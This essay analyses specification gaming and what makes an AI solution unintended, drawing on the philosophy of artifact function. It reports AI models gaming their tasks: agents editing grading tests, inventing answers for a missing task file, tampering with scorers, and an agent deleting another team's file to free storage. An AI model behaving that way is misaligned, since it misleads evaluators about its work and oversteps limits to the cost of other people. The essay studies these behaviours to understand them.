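# What makes an AI system's solution unintended rather than merely surprising

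## What separates an unintended solution from a surprising one

An artificial intelligence (AI) system receives its task through a specification, such as a score to raise, tests to pass, written instructions or an environment to act in. Systems often satisfy the specification in ways that the people who wrote it did not expect. People welcome some of these solutions as discoveries and call others cheating, malfunction or misuse, even when both kinds fully meet the stated goal. AI researchers usually call the second kind "unintended". Philosophers who study artifacts have long asked the closely related question of what makes a manufactured thing *for* one purpose rather than another, and they have given several competing answers.

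In a well-known case from the AI company DeepMind, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) retold an episode from that work in *Specification gaming*. The arm was meant to put a red block on top of a blue one, and it was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face while it was not touching the block. The arm turned the red block over so that the bottom face pointed upwards, and collected the reward without stacking anything.

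A reward is a number that a program computes from the system's actions and the state of its surroundings. Training repeatedly adjusts the system's internal settings so that its actions earn a larger total reward. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training therefore optimises the implemented reward, whatever the designer intended. Stacking was difficult, but flipping was easy and raised the reward.

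Stacking was the purpose in both accounts, but in the 2017 original the arm gamed a reward for an intermediate step, whereas in the 2020 retelling it games the objective itself. Popov and colleagues found that an arm learned nothing if it began every attempt with both bricks on the table and earned a reward only for a finished stack, because random movement is very unlikely to produce one. They added smaller rewards for earlier steps: 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, against 1 for the stack. The program counted a brick as grasped if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, on the assumption that only a brick in the gripper could be that high. The flip earned this grasping reward during a period when the program was measuring from the wrong point on the brick.

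Under other reward designs, one arm learned a grasp that was useless for stacking, and another never stacked because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward. Popov and colleagues eventually trained arms that stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

Krakovna and colleagues call the flip specification gaming, which they define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They contrast it with Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. The rules of Go define winning, so rewarding a program for winning matches its purpose, and an unusual way to win is good play. Krakovna and colleagues place the flip and Move 37 at opposite ends of a spectrum, but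 concede that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

Later definitions also rely on the word "intended" without settling what makes a solution intended, and they don't mention surprise. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as gaming if a model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead uses the term reward hacking, which some authors reserve for exploits during training and others use for any specification gaming. It separates flaws in the reward, such as the badly chosen face of the block, from environments with too few constraints, where a system avoids the challenge through a bug or an omission. The boundary between the two is fuzzy because the reward and the environment specify the task together.

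### Surprise and intention

Surprise is an observer's reaction. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, made it part of a test for "emergent" behaviour in engineered systems. A designer describes the system's small parts and their interactions, an observer describes what the whole system does, and the observer is surprised if it is not obvious how the first description leads to the second. Because people are easily surprised, Ronald and Sipper ask how quickly the surprise fades. It may disappear with enough experience, perhaps after years.

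In one of their scenarios, an engineer uses an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds control programs by variation and selection, to produce a robot that clears litter from office floors at night. The robot picks up 72% of the items it finds. The company's president is happy with this result and ready to pay, while the engineer, who cannot explain the robot's strange paths across the floor, is still amazed that it works at all.

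A solution is unintended because it fails to meet a standard, so it remains unintended even when everyone expects it. Evaluators of AI models now work on this basis. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025) gives its transcript reviewers a list of known cheating risks for each benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to repair a real bug in open-source software and tests check the repair, CAISI found five models that had edited the test files. The edits did not improve their scores, because the scoring system restores those files before grading. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined attempted to cheat some of the time. AISI staff read transcripts by hand to keep cheating out of the institute's published capability results.

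Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately gave models a chance to game the specification. In one of their eight settings, a model must answer a series of tasks, but the file that describes one task is empty. The researchers disclose in the prompt that the grader checks only whether every task has an answer in the right basic format. A model that invents an answer without mentioning the missing description has gamed the specification. The researchers count this behaviour as unintended even though they built the setting to catch it.

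| | Serves what the task is for | Departs from what the task is for |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | The trained arm picks up the brick and stacks it | A coding agent edits the tests that will grade its work |
| Unexpected | AlphaGo plays Move 37 | The arm flips the block over |

A solution is intended, in the sense used here, if it conforms to what the system or task is for, whether or not anyone had thought of it. Move 37 therefore belongs in the left-hand column, even though nobody at DeepMind had planned it. If "intended" meant "what somebody had in mind beforehand", every unexpected solution would be unintended, and the term wouldn't distinguish Move 37 from the flip.

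Expectations about a model can change while the standard for what counts as unintended stays the same. The safety firm Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios that tempt an agent to fool its scoring system or cross a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of them and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. A reader of those results should be very surprised to catch Astra tampering with a scorer and hardly surprised to catch Flash doing it, though the tampering would be equally unintended in both cases.

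The standard for judging a solution can also change while the behaviour stays the same. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures. If METR counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, beyond the range in which it considers its test reliable. Both estimates were based on the same behaviour, scored under different rules for what counts as doing the task.

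### Function, malfunction, design error and misuse

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* explains that philosophers usually define an artifact as an object made intentionally for a purpose. Some extend the term to software and even to actions, so the program that controls a robot arm readily qualifies. The flip is more doubtful because nobody set out to make it. It resembles a woodcarver's shavings, which the definition excludes. It seems safer to ask what the controller and the task are for, and to judge the flip by the answer.

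An artifact's function is what it is for, not everything it happens to do. A laptop fan cools the computer and also makes noise, but only the cooling is its function. (The "function" in "reward function" is a mathematical rule that assigns a number to each situation, and implies nothing about purpose.) A proper function is what an artifact is supposed to do, so failing to do it counts against the artifact. An artifact malfunctions when it fails to perform its proper function under the conditions its makers built it for. A fan that stops spinning while the laptop sits on an ordinary desk has malfunctioned, but one that stops inside a hot oven has not.

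A design error is a fault in the plan. Bug zappers are meant to reduce the number of mosquitoes around a house, but some evidence suggests that they may increase it. If that is right, a zapper with no manufacturing defects can kill insects exactly as its designers planned and still defeat its purpose, and repairing that zapper would not help.

Misuse is the user's fault. If somebody puts a dinner plate on a lit hob and it cracks, neither the plate nor its design is to blame, and many warranties cover only damage from proper use. But unusual use is not always misuse. Plenty of people keep plates under potted plants, and nobody objects, even though plates aren't meant for that. Misuse is use outside the *accepted* plan for an artifact, and people can accept more uses than the maker had in mind.

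A surprising solution is legitimate novelty if it serves the purpose and breaks no condition on the means. Suppose an inventor builds a can opener on a principle nobody has tried before. If it opens cans and leaves no metal in the food, its strangeness doesn't matter. One of Gray Swan's scenarios, as Faisal describes it, shows why the definition needs the condition on means. An agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. This freed up space, but it broke a condition that any colleague would have taken for granted, whether or not the instructions stated it.

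The flip is not legitimate novelty, since the red block never reached the top of the blue one. It is not misuse, because nobody operated the arm outside its plan. Choosing between malfunction and design error is harder. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the flip to the specification rather than the learning algorithm, which makes it a design error, although they add that a loophole can be a good sign for someone who is only testing algorithms. But if the trained controller's proper function is stacking, then a controller that flips blocks is malfunctioning, even though the cause is the reward. The label depends on where the controller's function comes from, which philosophers disagree about.

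### Tests for a theory of function

Philosophers agree more about what a good theory of artifact function should achieve. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga collects the requirements they widely accept, while granting that none is beyond dispute, before defending a theory that combines intention with reproduction. Some requirements concern the theory's form. A theory should draw no hard line between artifacts and living things, and it should, if possible, use "function" in a single sense. Artiga ranks the single sense lowest, as a goal worth pursuing that may be unattainable. The other five requirements describe how functions behave, and each has consequences for AI.

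A theory of function must distinguish functions from side effects. This matters for AI systems because they have many dependable effects that nobody wanted. The arm in the block case moved a brick, turned it upside down and raised its bottom face. If every dependable effect were a function, turning bricks over would be one of the arm's functions, and doing so would not exploit a loophole.

A theory must also set a norm. Hearts are supposed to pump blood and computer fans are supposed to cool computers, and a heart or fan that does not do so falls short. Without a norm, "unintended" could mean at most that somebody did not expect a solution or did not like it, and neither would show that anything was wrong with the flip. The engineer in Ronald and Sipper's story did not foresee the litter robot's paths, but that did not make the robot any worse.

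A function should also help explain things, as cooling helps explain why a laptop has a fan and why the fan has its shape. The obvious explanation of the block flip is that flipping was rewarded in training. If the arm had learned to stack properly, the explanation would be of the same kind. So if what training selected determines the arm's function, flipping qualifies as much as stacking would. But the arm, the simulator and the reward all exist because the researchers wanted blocks stacked, and by that explanation the flip is a failure. Both explanations are true, so a theory of function needs a further reason to judge the arm by one rather than the other.

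The first example of a new kind of artifact can have a function. Gideon Sundback's first zipper was for joining two edges of cloth, even though none of its ancestors had done so successfully. Training regularly produces first examples, since each run may yield a controller unlike any before it, and an unexpected solution often has no track record. If having a function required a history of successful copies, the first arm that flipped a block would not yet have been for anything, and nobody could fault it.

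Finally, an artifact can have a function that it never fulfils. Artiga's examples include the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet against the evil eye, and a machine whose inventor claimed in 2013 that it could bring the future into the present. The bug zapper is another example, if it really does attract more mosquitoes than it kills. Popov and colleagues started some robot arms with both bricks on the table and rewarded them only for a finished stack. These arms never learned to stack, though others learned from the same reward when an already trained controller began each attempt for them. Stacking was still the function of the arms that failed, which is why the researchers could record the result as a failure.

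In another setting that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, but one test expects a wrong answer, so no correct program can pass them all. In the default version, the model may decline to submit anything. The purpose of the exercise is still to write correct code, so a model that writes its program to satisfy the faulty test has gamed the exercise, even though an honest attempt could not have earned full marks.

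## Function from designers' intentions

The researchers who built the stacking arm wanted it to stack bricks. On one view, that intention alone determines what the arm is for, whatever it later learns to do. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls this the typical view of artifacts but argues that it is "fatally flawed".

The philosopher Karen Neander stated the view clearly by contrasting artifacts with the parts of living things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Neander held that a biological trait such as a wing acquires its function over a long history of natural selection, while an artifact has its function as soon as a designer chooses it for an effect the designer expects or hopes it will have. The designer doesn't have to make the artifact. Somebody who takes off a shoe and knocks in a nail with the heel gives the heel the function of hammering.

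John Searle calls functions of this kind "agentive" because they come from agents with purposes, and adds that some depend on the attitudes of a whole group. Gold bars and bitcoin have little in common physically, but both can serve as money if people collectively accept them as such.

The view applies well to the artifacts that AI training produces. If somebody built a controller to stack bricks, then stacking bricks is its function, even if it is the first of its kind and never succeeds. Turning bricks over is a side effect, however reliably the arm does it, because nobody built the arm for that. Even Ruth Millikan, whose theory otherwise rests on an artifact's history, relies on the inventor's intention when a device is the first of its kind.

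Calling a solution unintended need not be as subjective as calling it surprising, even if functions come from people's minds. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, rejects the assumption that whatever depends on minds is not fully real. Debts and driving licences could not exist without minds, but they do exist. Baker grants that no arrangement of particles amounts to a malfunction apart from human concepts and interests, but still holds that the malfunction that destroyed the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 was as real as the shuttle. Surprise depends on what an observer believes, whereas an observer can be wrong about a malfunction because it depends on what the makers meant the artifact to do.

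### Baker's conditions for malfunction

Not every failure is a malfunction. Baker proposes, as a first attempt, that an event is a malfunction of an artifact if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. The artifact fails to perform its intended function, and that function is one that it is physically possible to perform.
2. The failure occurs when a competent operator tries to use the artifact for its intended function, under the conditions its designers made it for.

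Baker allows that a perpetual motion machine and an amulet have functions, but reserves the word "malfunction" for functions that are physically possible to perform. So a perpetual motion machine that stops, or an amulet that fails to protect its wearer, hasn't malfunctioned. The requirement of a competent operator excludes a computer that does nothing useful because a two-year-old is at the keyboard. The requirement about conditions excludes a car with an empty tank, since nobody intends a car to run without fuel.

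Suppose that, in the block flip Krakovna and colleagues describe, the researchers have finished training and are running the controller. They intended it to put the red block on top of the blue one, but it only turns the red block over. Stacking is physically possible, since Popov and colleagues later trained arms that did it. The people running the controller know how to operate it, and they want a stack. The conditions are the ones they planned for, because both blocks are within the arm's reach in the simulation used for training. The flip meets every part of Baker's test, so the controller has malfunctioned.

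Under Baker's conditions, the flip can be both a design error and a malfunction. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification for it, and Baker lists defective design among the *sources* of malfunction, along with badly chosen materials, faulty materials and damage. Baker gives the example of the Ford Pinto, a car whose petrol tank exploded on impact. The flip is a malfunction of the controller, caused by a design error in the reward.

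The verdict is different for other artifacts in the same experiment. The learning algorithm was meant to find behaviour that earns a high reward, and it did, so it worked. The reward program was meant to score stacking above everything else. It calculated correctly but still rewarded a flip, so it failed because of its design. Whether "the AI" malfunctioned therefore depends on which of these artifacts one means.

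Toyoshima and Jansen, in *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, describe Jansen's earlier distinction between having a malfunction and malfunctioning. A car whose ignition plug is soaked with fuel *has a malfunction* even while it stands in the garage, because it would not start. It *is malfunctioning* only when somebody tries to start it and fails. In the same way, a finished controller that would flip blocks has a malfunction while it sits unused on a disk. It is harder to say either of an arm in its first hour of training, because the researchers are still making it.

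The exclusion for missing fuel is difficult to apply to general-purpose systems because their developers can't specify the conditions they had in mind as exactly as a car's designers can. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models an empty task file, the models resembled a car with no petrol, so failing to complete the task was not a malfunction. Inventing an answer without mentioning the missing task description looks much worse. But Baker's conditions count this as a malfunction only if the developers meant the model to cope with missing files, which they probably did, since files go missing in any office.

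### Intentions about solutions nobody foresaw

The flip is an easy case because the researchers plainly wanted something else. In general, designers have no thoughts about a solution that never occurred to them. If functions come from intentions, there must be a way to decide whether such a solution falls within the designer's intention. "What the designer intended" can be read in at least three ways.

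Taken most literally, an intention covers only what the designer had in mind. The stacking researchers had in mind a red block resting on a blue one, which the arm did not produce, so the flip is unintended. Move 37 is intended if AlphaGo's designers had in mind only winning by the rules. But people often don't think about a task in much detail. Somebody who tells an agent to free up storage may have in mind only more free space, in which case deleting a file that another team is using would count as intended.

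In *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, Koslicki (2023) examines a defence of makers' intentions that redescribes those intentions afterwards so that they give the right answer. Suppose that Alexander Graham Bell meant the telephone as an aid for people with impaired hearing. A defender could say that Bell's real aim was more general, to convert sound into electronic signals, and that this aim covers long-distance calls as well. Koslicki objects that this misdescribes what Bell was trying to do. The same method would let us count the flip as intended, by saying that the researchers wanted an arm that handles blocks skilfully.

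A broader reading counts a solution as unintended if the designer would have rejected it when asked. This works better for the storage agent, because hardly anyone would agree to delete a colleague's file. It also counts the flip as unintended if the researchers are asked whether the arm may turn the red block over and leave nothing on top of the blue one. But the answer depends on the wording. If they are asked only whether the arm may earn a reward by raising the red block's bottom face, they would say yes, as they in effect did when they wrote the reward.

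Good solutions can also fail this test. If DeepMind had asked a Go expert about Move 37 before the match, the expert might have called it a mistake. The objection would have been that the move was a poor way to win, not that it wasn't a way of winning at all, but a bare "no" could mean either.

Both problems are smaller if the designer decides whether to endorse the solution only after hearing a full description of it, including how it works and its consequences. For the flip, that description includes the fact that nothing ends up on the blue block, and for Move 37, it includes the rest of the game.

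| What counts as intended | Flipped block | Move 37 | Deleting another team's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer had in mind | Unintended | Intended, if the designer had only winning in mind | Intended, if the designer pictured only free space |
| Whatever the designer would not reject if asked | Unintended, unless the question mentions only the bottom face | Depends on whether the designer sees the point of the move | Unintended |
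| What the designer would endorse after a full description | Unintended | Intended | Unintended |

Asking whether designers endorse a solution after a full description gives the best verdicts on these cases, but the answer may depend on hindsight. Suppose the researchers watch the flip and realise that a warehouse would pay for an arm that turns boxes over. They now know everything about the flip, and they endorse it. If their endorsement settles the matter, the arm never malfunctioned, and any accident becomes intended as soon as somebody finds a use for it. A developer whose model has earned a high test score would also have a motive to judge leniently how the model earned it.

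The best protection is to judge a solution by the aims the designer held when setting the task, even if the designer has since learned new facts about the solution. The researchers wanted a stack, so the flip was unintended, and it would stay unintended even if they later found a customer for it. If they then kept the arm for turning boxes, they would give it a new function from that point on. Evidence from before the run is especially useful because nobody has a result to defend yet. For instance, Popov and colleagues had set a much larger reward for a finished stack than for a grasp, which is good evidence that they cared most about stacking.

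Sometimes a designer's earlier aims don't determine whether a solution was intended. A researcher testing a learning algorithm may want a robot arm to stack a block and also want to see the algorithm find unexpected routes to reward, without having ranked these aims. If the arm then flips the block instead of stacking it and the researcher is delighted, there may be no fact about whether the flip was intended.

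### The right result by an unintended route

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent with a natural language interface, whose function is to plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, across one or more domains, in line with the user's expectations. A system's function is roughly what its designers intend it to do, so the definition depends on their intentions.

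They compare this with a definition based on capabilities. Suppose a system sends an email for its user, but not in the way the user expected. If an assistant is a system that acts in line with its user's expectations, this system is not an assistant, but if an assistant is a system that is supposed to act that way, this one is a malfunctioning assistant. Human job titles also depend on what people are supposed to do. People are sales assistants because they are supposed to recommend products to customers, even on days when they do it badly.

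Gabriel and colleagues say they constructed their definition of "assistant" to be useful in ethical and social analysis, rather than to discover what the word already means. Their choice is therefore evidence that designers' intentions are a convenient standard for discussing AI failures, but it is not an independent argument that functions come from intentions.

The definition distinguishes two kinds of failure. A system is "malfunctioning" if it fails to realise its intended function, and "functioning improperly" if it achieves that function through an unintended mechanism. The arm that flips the block is malfunctioning. An arm would be functioning improperly if it stacked the red block on the blue one by exploiting a simulator bug that made blocks jump, a method that would be useless with real blocks.

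Toyoshima and Jansen use "malfunctioning" for both, because they define a malfunctioning artifact as one that has a function but does not perform it in the way it is supposed to. This is partly a choice of words, but the narrower usage has a practical advantage, because a test that checks only the final position of the blocks will catch the arm that never stacks but miss the arm that makes blocks jump.

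If an "unintended mechanism" is one that the designers would reject after a full description, judging by their original aims, the simulator bug counts as unintended and Move 37 does not. The term can't mean a mechanism that nobody had in mind, because AlphaGo would then have been functioning improperly when it won with the help of Move 37.

### Parts that nobody designed

Almost every mechanism in a trained neural network is one that nobody had in mind. Engineers choose the network's general layout and training procedure, but they don't write its internal workings by hand. Hurshman (2024), in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?*, argues that the components of these networks lack functions derived from intentions, because engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about what the components do.

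*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, contains a reply to Hurshman. It is mainly about what the internal states of AI models represent, which it explains in terms of what those states are for. An AI system has a "deployment function" to do something if people design, deploy or use it for that purpose. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if its training consisted of predicting the next word in a text. A component of the chatbot has a function if it does something in particular that contributes to the chatbot's function, even if the engineers have no beliefs about the component.

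The abstract supports this with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form plate-like structures and resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would withstand the sea. According to the abstract, the minerals therefore had the function of forming the plates.

The reply is convincing for systems that work but less helpful for the controller that flips blocks. That controller never stacks, so it's hard to see how any of its parts contributes to stacking, and without such a contribution none of them has a function. According to the abstract, a component malfunctions if it fails to make its characteristic contribution, but the parts of a one-off controller may have no characteristic contribution to make. An engineer could say that the controller as a whole had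 failed without being able to say which part had, and that is enough to judge the flip. Hurshman's argument concerns components, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't affect the function of the whole arm.

If the phrase "design, deploy or use" means that any use confers a function, then a chatbot that somebody uses to write scam emails has the function of writing them. It would malfunction when it refused, and no use of it could count as misuse. Neander's view has the same problem with the shoe, because hammering seems to be as much a function of the heel as supporting a foot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who derive functions from intentions can separate proper functions from incidental uses only if they find a difference between the intentions themselves.

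Toyoshima and Jansen show how hard it can be to distinguish designing an object from planning to use it. They imagine two pebbles, one that somebody intends to use against evil spirits and another as a paperweight. On a common view, the first is an artifact (an amulet) and the second is just a stone that someone plans to use. But the two intentions look much alike, and it is not obvious why only the first should count as design.

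### Limits on the maker's authority

One way to preserve the idea of misuse is to let the original maker decide what an object is for. Koslicki thinks this gives makers far too much authority, and borrows an example from Hilary Kornblith in which the inventor of the carabiner, the metal clip that climbers use, had some other purpose in mind. Koslicki suggests that this purpose was to serve as a weapon for self-defence. If every later user treats carabiners as connectors, it seems absurd to insist that they are really weapons. Bell's telephone raises the same problem, if Bell did mean it as a hearing aid.

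Koslicki considers three replies besides redescribing Bell's aim in more general terms. The first is that the telephone has both functions, but then modern hearing aids and telephones belong to a single kind, and the hearing aids are closer to what Bell wanted. The second is to let either makers or users determine the function, which gives no answer when they disagree. The third and most promising comes from Simon Evnine, who argues that people who deliberately change the accepted use of a thing can become the makers of a new artifact. A community that reclaims a slur creates a new word with the old spelling once the new usage takes hold. Likewise, the people who turned Bell's hearing aid into a means of long-distance communication created a new kind of device.

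Evnine's reply applies well to AI. A company may adapt a general model to a job its developers never considered, and so make something with its own function. The scammer's chatbot is different, because one person's use of it has not changed any accepted practice.

Koslicki also argues that intention-based accounts make creation too easy. Nobody can turn a pen into a thermometer by announcing that it is one, or by hanging it near a window. Defenders of these accounts usually answer that the maker has to succeed to some extent. Amie Thomasson requires a "largely successful" intention, and Baker requires a maker who knows how to build the thing and is reasonably successful at it.

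If only a largely successful attempt produces a stacking arm, a controller that never stacks may not be a stacking arm, and then it can't malfunction as one. It seems better to require only that the attempt produce something suited to the task, such as an arm that can reach a block and move it. Koslicki instead considers what an artifact could do after a suitable repair. A can opener that doesn't work is still a can opener if a repair would enable it to open cans. But retraining can fit a neural network for a great many tasks, so by this test the same controller could be a stacker, a thrower and a sorter at once. Koslicki acknowledges the general problem of separating an artifact's function from its many accidental uses, such as using a screwdriver as a weapon. For the arm, the researchers' aim singles out stacking as the function.

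Koslicki also objects that a single intention can't distinguish mass-produced objects from one another. For example, a baker may make twelve cookies with one intention. This problem concerns what makes each cookie the individual it is. It doesn't affect the cookies' function, and a single intention can also cover a hundred controllers from a hundred training runs.

Some artifacts have useful effects that nobody intended, which sociologists call latent functions. Koslicki mentions clay pots found in Iraq in 1936. The pots seem able to work as batteries, although people made them long before anyone understood electricity scientifically. Koslicki treats the case as controversial, but if the pots are batteries, their makers' intentions can't be the reason.

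A defender of intentions can reply that the pots produce a current but aren't for producing one. Nobody would call a pot defective because its current was weak. A trail that forms because many walkers happen to choose the same route is a harder case, since it seems to be for walking along even though nobody set out to make it. But later walkers choose it for that purpose, and on Neander's view people can give a thing a function by selecting it. Similarly, the arm can turn things over, but that isn't its function until somebody wants to use it that way.

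Koslicki's last case is meant to show that makers and users can be wrong together. Suppose someone invents an amulet to ward off evil spirits and a community adopts it for that purpose. Evil spirits don't exist, so the amulet can't ward them off, and Koslicki suggests that it might be more accurate to classify it as jewellery. But the community is mistaken about what the amulet can do, and a theory of function doesn't have to give people authority over that. An amulet can be *supposed* to ward off spirits even though no amulet ever will, just as Gabriel and colleagues' assistant is supposed to send the right email even when it sends the wrong one.

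These replies all start from the designer's intention. Beth Preston disputes that starting point, arguing that a culture reproduces people's intentions along with its artifacts.

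## Function from selection history and causal role

Preston argues that cultures reproduce intentions along with artifacts. If so, functions may not begin with intentions. People make plates today because earlier people made plates and ate from them, and they get the wish to make plates from a society that already has them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Preston concludes that it no longer makes sense to ask whether the purpose or the proper function came first. Crawford Elder similarly holds that makers' intentions depend on the process by which artifacts are copied, and do not start or control it. The wish for a robot arm that stacks bricks likewise arose in a culture that already had toy bricks and robot arms.

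A standard based on history would be harder to adjust after the fact than one based on intentions. A developer who likes an unexpected result can reinterpret what the team wanted, but can't change which earlier devices people copied, or why. Preston takes the historical account of proper function from Ruth Millikan, who devised it to cover body parts, words, customs and tools.

### Direct and derived proper functions

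A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Hearts exist today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and have offspring that also had hearts. The noise didn't contribute to this, so it is a side effect.

Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, generalises from cases like this. Roughly, an item has a *direct* proper function F if:

1. it is a copy of earlier items, or a copy of a copy;
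2. those earlier items performed F, partly because of features that the copying passed on;
3. the item exists because they performed F.

In *Biofunctions*, Millikan (2002) explains that the full definition also requires the lineage to have survived because items with the relevant feature produced the effect and items without it did not. Without this contrast, every stage of any repeating cycle would have a function.

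A deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing because it descends from ears that heard, so its history sets a norm that it fails to meet. Millikan calls this a "proper function", using "proper" in the old sense of "one's own", and the norm implies no approval. A landmine that doesn't explode has failed to do what it is supposed to do, even if everyone is glad that it didn't explode.

Millikan argues that an item's present features can't set such a norm. A piece of driftwood may look exactly like an oar without being one, and a can opener that doesn't work may have little in common with any that does. Present features also don't determine the conditions in which an item ought to work. A mouse runs from cats only in suitable conditions, and the normal conditions for this behaviour are roughly those in which it helped the mouse's ancestors to survive. They can't simply be the average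 conditions for mice. If somebody threw every mouse but one into outer space, the average mouse would be in a vacuum, but a vacuum wouldn't be normal for the remaining mouse.

Under this theory, if a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person came together by chance, its heart would not be *for* pumping blood, because the double would have no ancestors. Millikan accepts this strange consequence.

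The first can opener had no ancestors either, so Millikan adds *derived* proper functions, which an item gets from whatever produced it. A chameleon's skin contains a mechanism whose direct function is to rearrange pigment so that the skin matches whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on a shade of brown that no chameleon has met before, the mechanism's function is to produce that shade. The skin's new color has no selection history, but it has the derived function of hiding the chameleon.

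Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, states the conditions more exactly. A product has F2 as a derived function if:

1. its producer has two functions, F1 and F2;
2. the producer performs F2 by first performing F1;
3. the producer made the item in roughly the way that has led to success at F1 in the past.

For the chameleon, F1 is matching the skin to its surroundings and F2 is hiding the animal. The word "roughly" in the third condition allows for defective products. A false belief, for example, is still a belief, even though the process that formed it went wrong.

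Human intentions produce artifacts. Millikan holds that evolution gave intentions a function, which is to bring about what the person intends. If somebody sets out to make a can opener, the result has the derived function of opening cans, even if it works on a new principle and never opens one. An ordinary can opener has this function both because its makers intended it to open cans and because the earlier can openers it was copied from opened them.

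Learning can confer derived functions too. A baby sea otter learns to eat whatever its mother eats. The state this learning produces in the baby has the derived function of getting it to collect and eat that particular food, whether sea urchins or abalone.

### Training as selection

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that this can establish norms much as natural selection does. In both processes, something with features that can persist or change receives inputs from an environment and produces outputs that affect it, and feedback determines which features persist. For the stacking arm, the thing with features is the network with its weights, the environment is the simulated table, the inputs are the positions of the arm and bricks, the outputs are the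 arm's movements, and the feedback is the reward. On Butlin's account, a feature has the function of producing whatever effect caused it to persist.

A thing can persist because of an effect that isn't its function. Christopher Boorse's example is a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, though poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin thinks learning is a better candidate for a source of functions because it builds up complex abilities and lets systems reach outcomes reliably. Every real learning process also comes from natural selection or design, so it already has a function.

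Butlin distinguishes functions from goals by comparing two systems. AlexNet (2012) learned to sort images into 1,000 categories by supervised learning. For each image, the training program compared AlexNet's answer with the correct label and adjusted the weights. AlexNet's answers had no effect on which image came next. DQN (2015) learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning. It received the screen image and changes in the score, and its moves affected what appeared next. Sometimes it had to make a move that earned nothing to reach a position where it could score.

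DQN learns an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts this estimate in the direction of an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot arm learns this way. It moves towards a block and gets no reward, and its current estimate for that move is 0. From its new position it can flip the block, and its estimate for flipping is 0.25. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.25 − 0 = 0.225, so the estimate for moving towards the block rises, and movements that make the flip possible get credit for it.

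Butlin concludes that DQN has a goal, while AlexNet has only functions. DQN's training is sensitive to how its outputs change its later inputs, so its moves can be explained by what they contribute to reward over a whole game. If engineers trained a second network by supervised learning to copy DQN's every move, the copy would behave identically but would have no goal of this kind. DQN would keep its goal even if engineers froze its weights, because the goal depends on how its behaviour arose.

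Like AlexNet, language models that have only learned to predict the next word do not meet Butlin's conditions for having a goal, because their outputs did not affect their inputs during training, although they do when the model writes a long reply. A model that is then trained by reinforcement learning to complete tasks with many steps seems to meet the conditions.

This account has the uncomfortable implication that the arm that flipped the block was working properly. The weights responsible for the flip persisted because flipping raised the reward, so on this account flipping is their function. The arm would have malfunctioned if a fault had made it leave the block upright.

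Describing the selected effect differently doesn't make stacking a function of the arm's behavior. Millikan points out that a biological trait usually has a series of functions, each of which helps to bring about the next. Here, flipping the block raises its bottom face, which raises the reward. Stacking is not part of this series if the arm never stacked a block during training.

One could argue that training doesn't establish direct functions, because Millikan's direct functions require copying and a weight update changes a network without copying it. Roloff describes a broader theory from Justin Garson and David Papineau, in which it is enough that some members of a population persist longer than others because of their effects. But it isn't clear that the successive settings of a single network form a population. If training establishes no direct functions, the arm has no function unless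 it gets one from somewhere else.

### From the designer to the controller

The concept of a derived function lets us say again that the arm failed. The researchers intended the blocks to be stacked, so they built a training process whose function was to produce a controller that would stack them. In Roloff's terms, F1 is producing the controller and F2 is getting the blocks stacked. The process produced this controller in roughly the way it produces successful ones, with the same algorithm and the same kind of update. Stacking is therefore the controller's derived function, and a controller that flips blocks fails to perform it.

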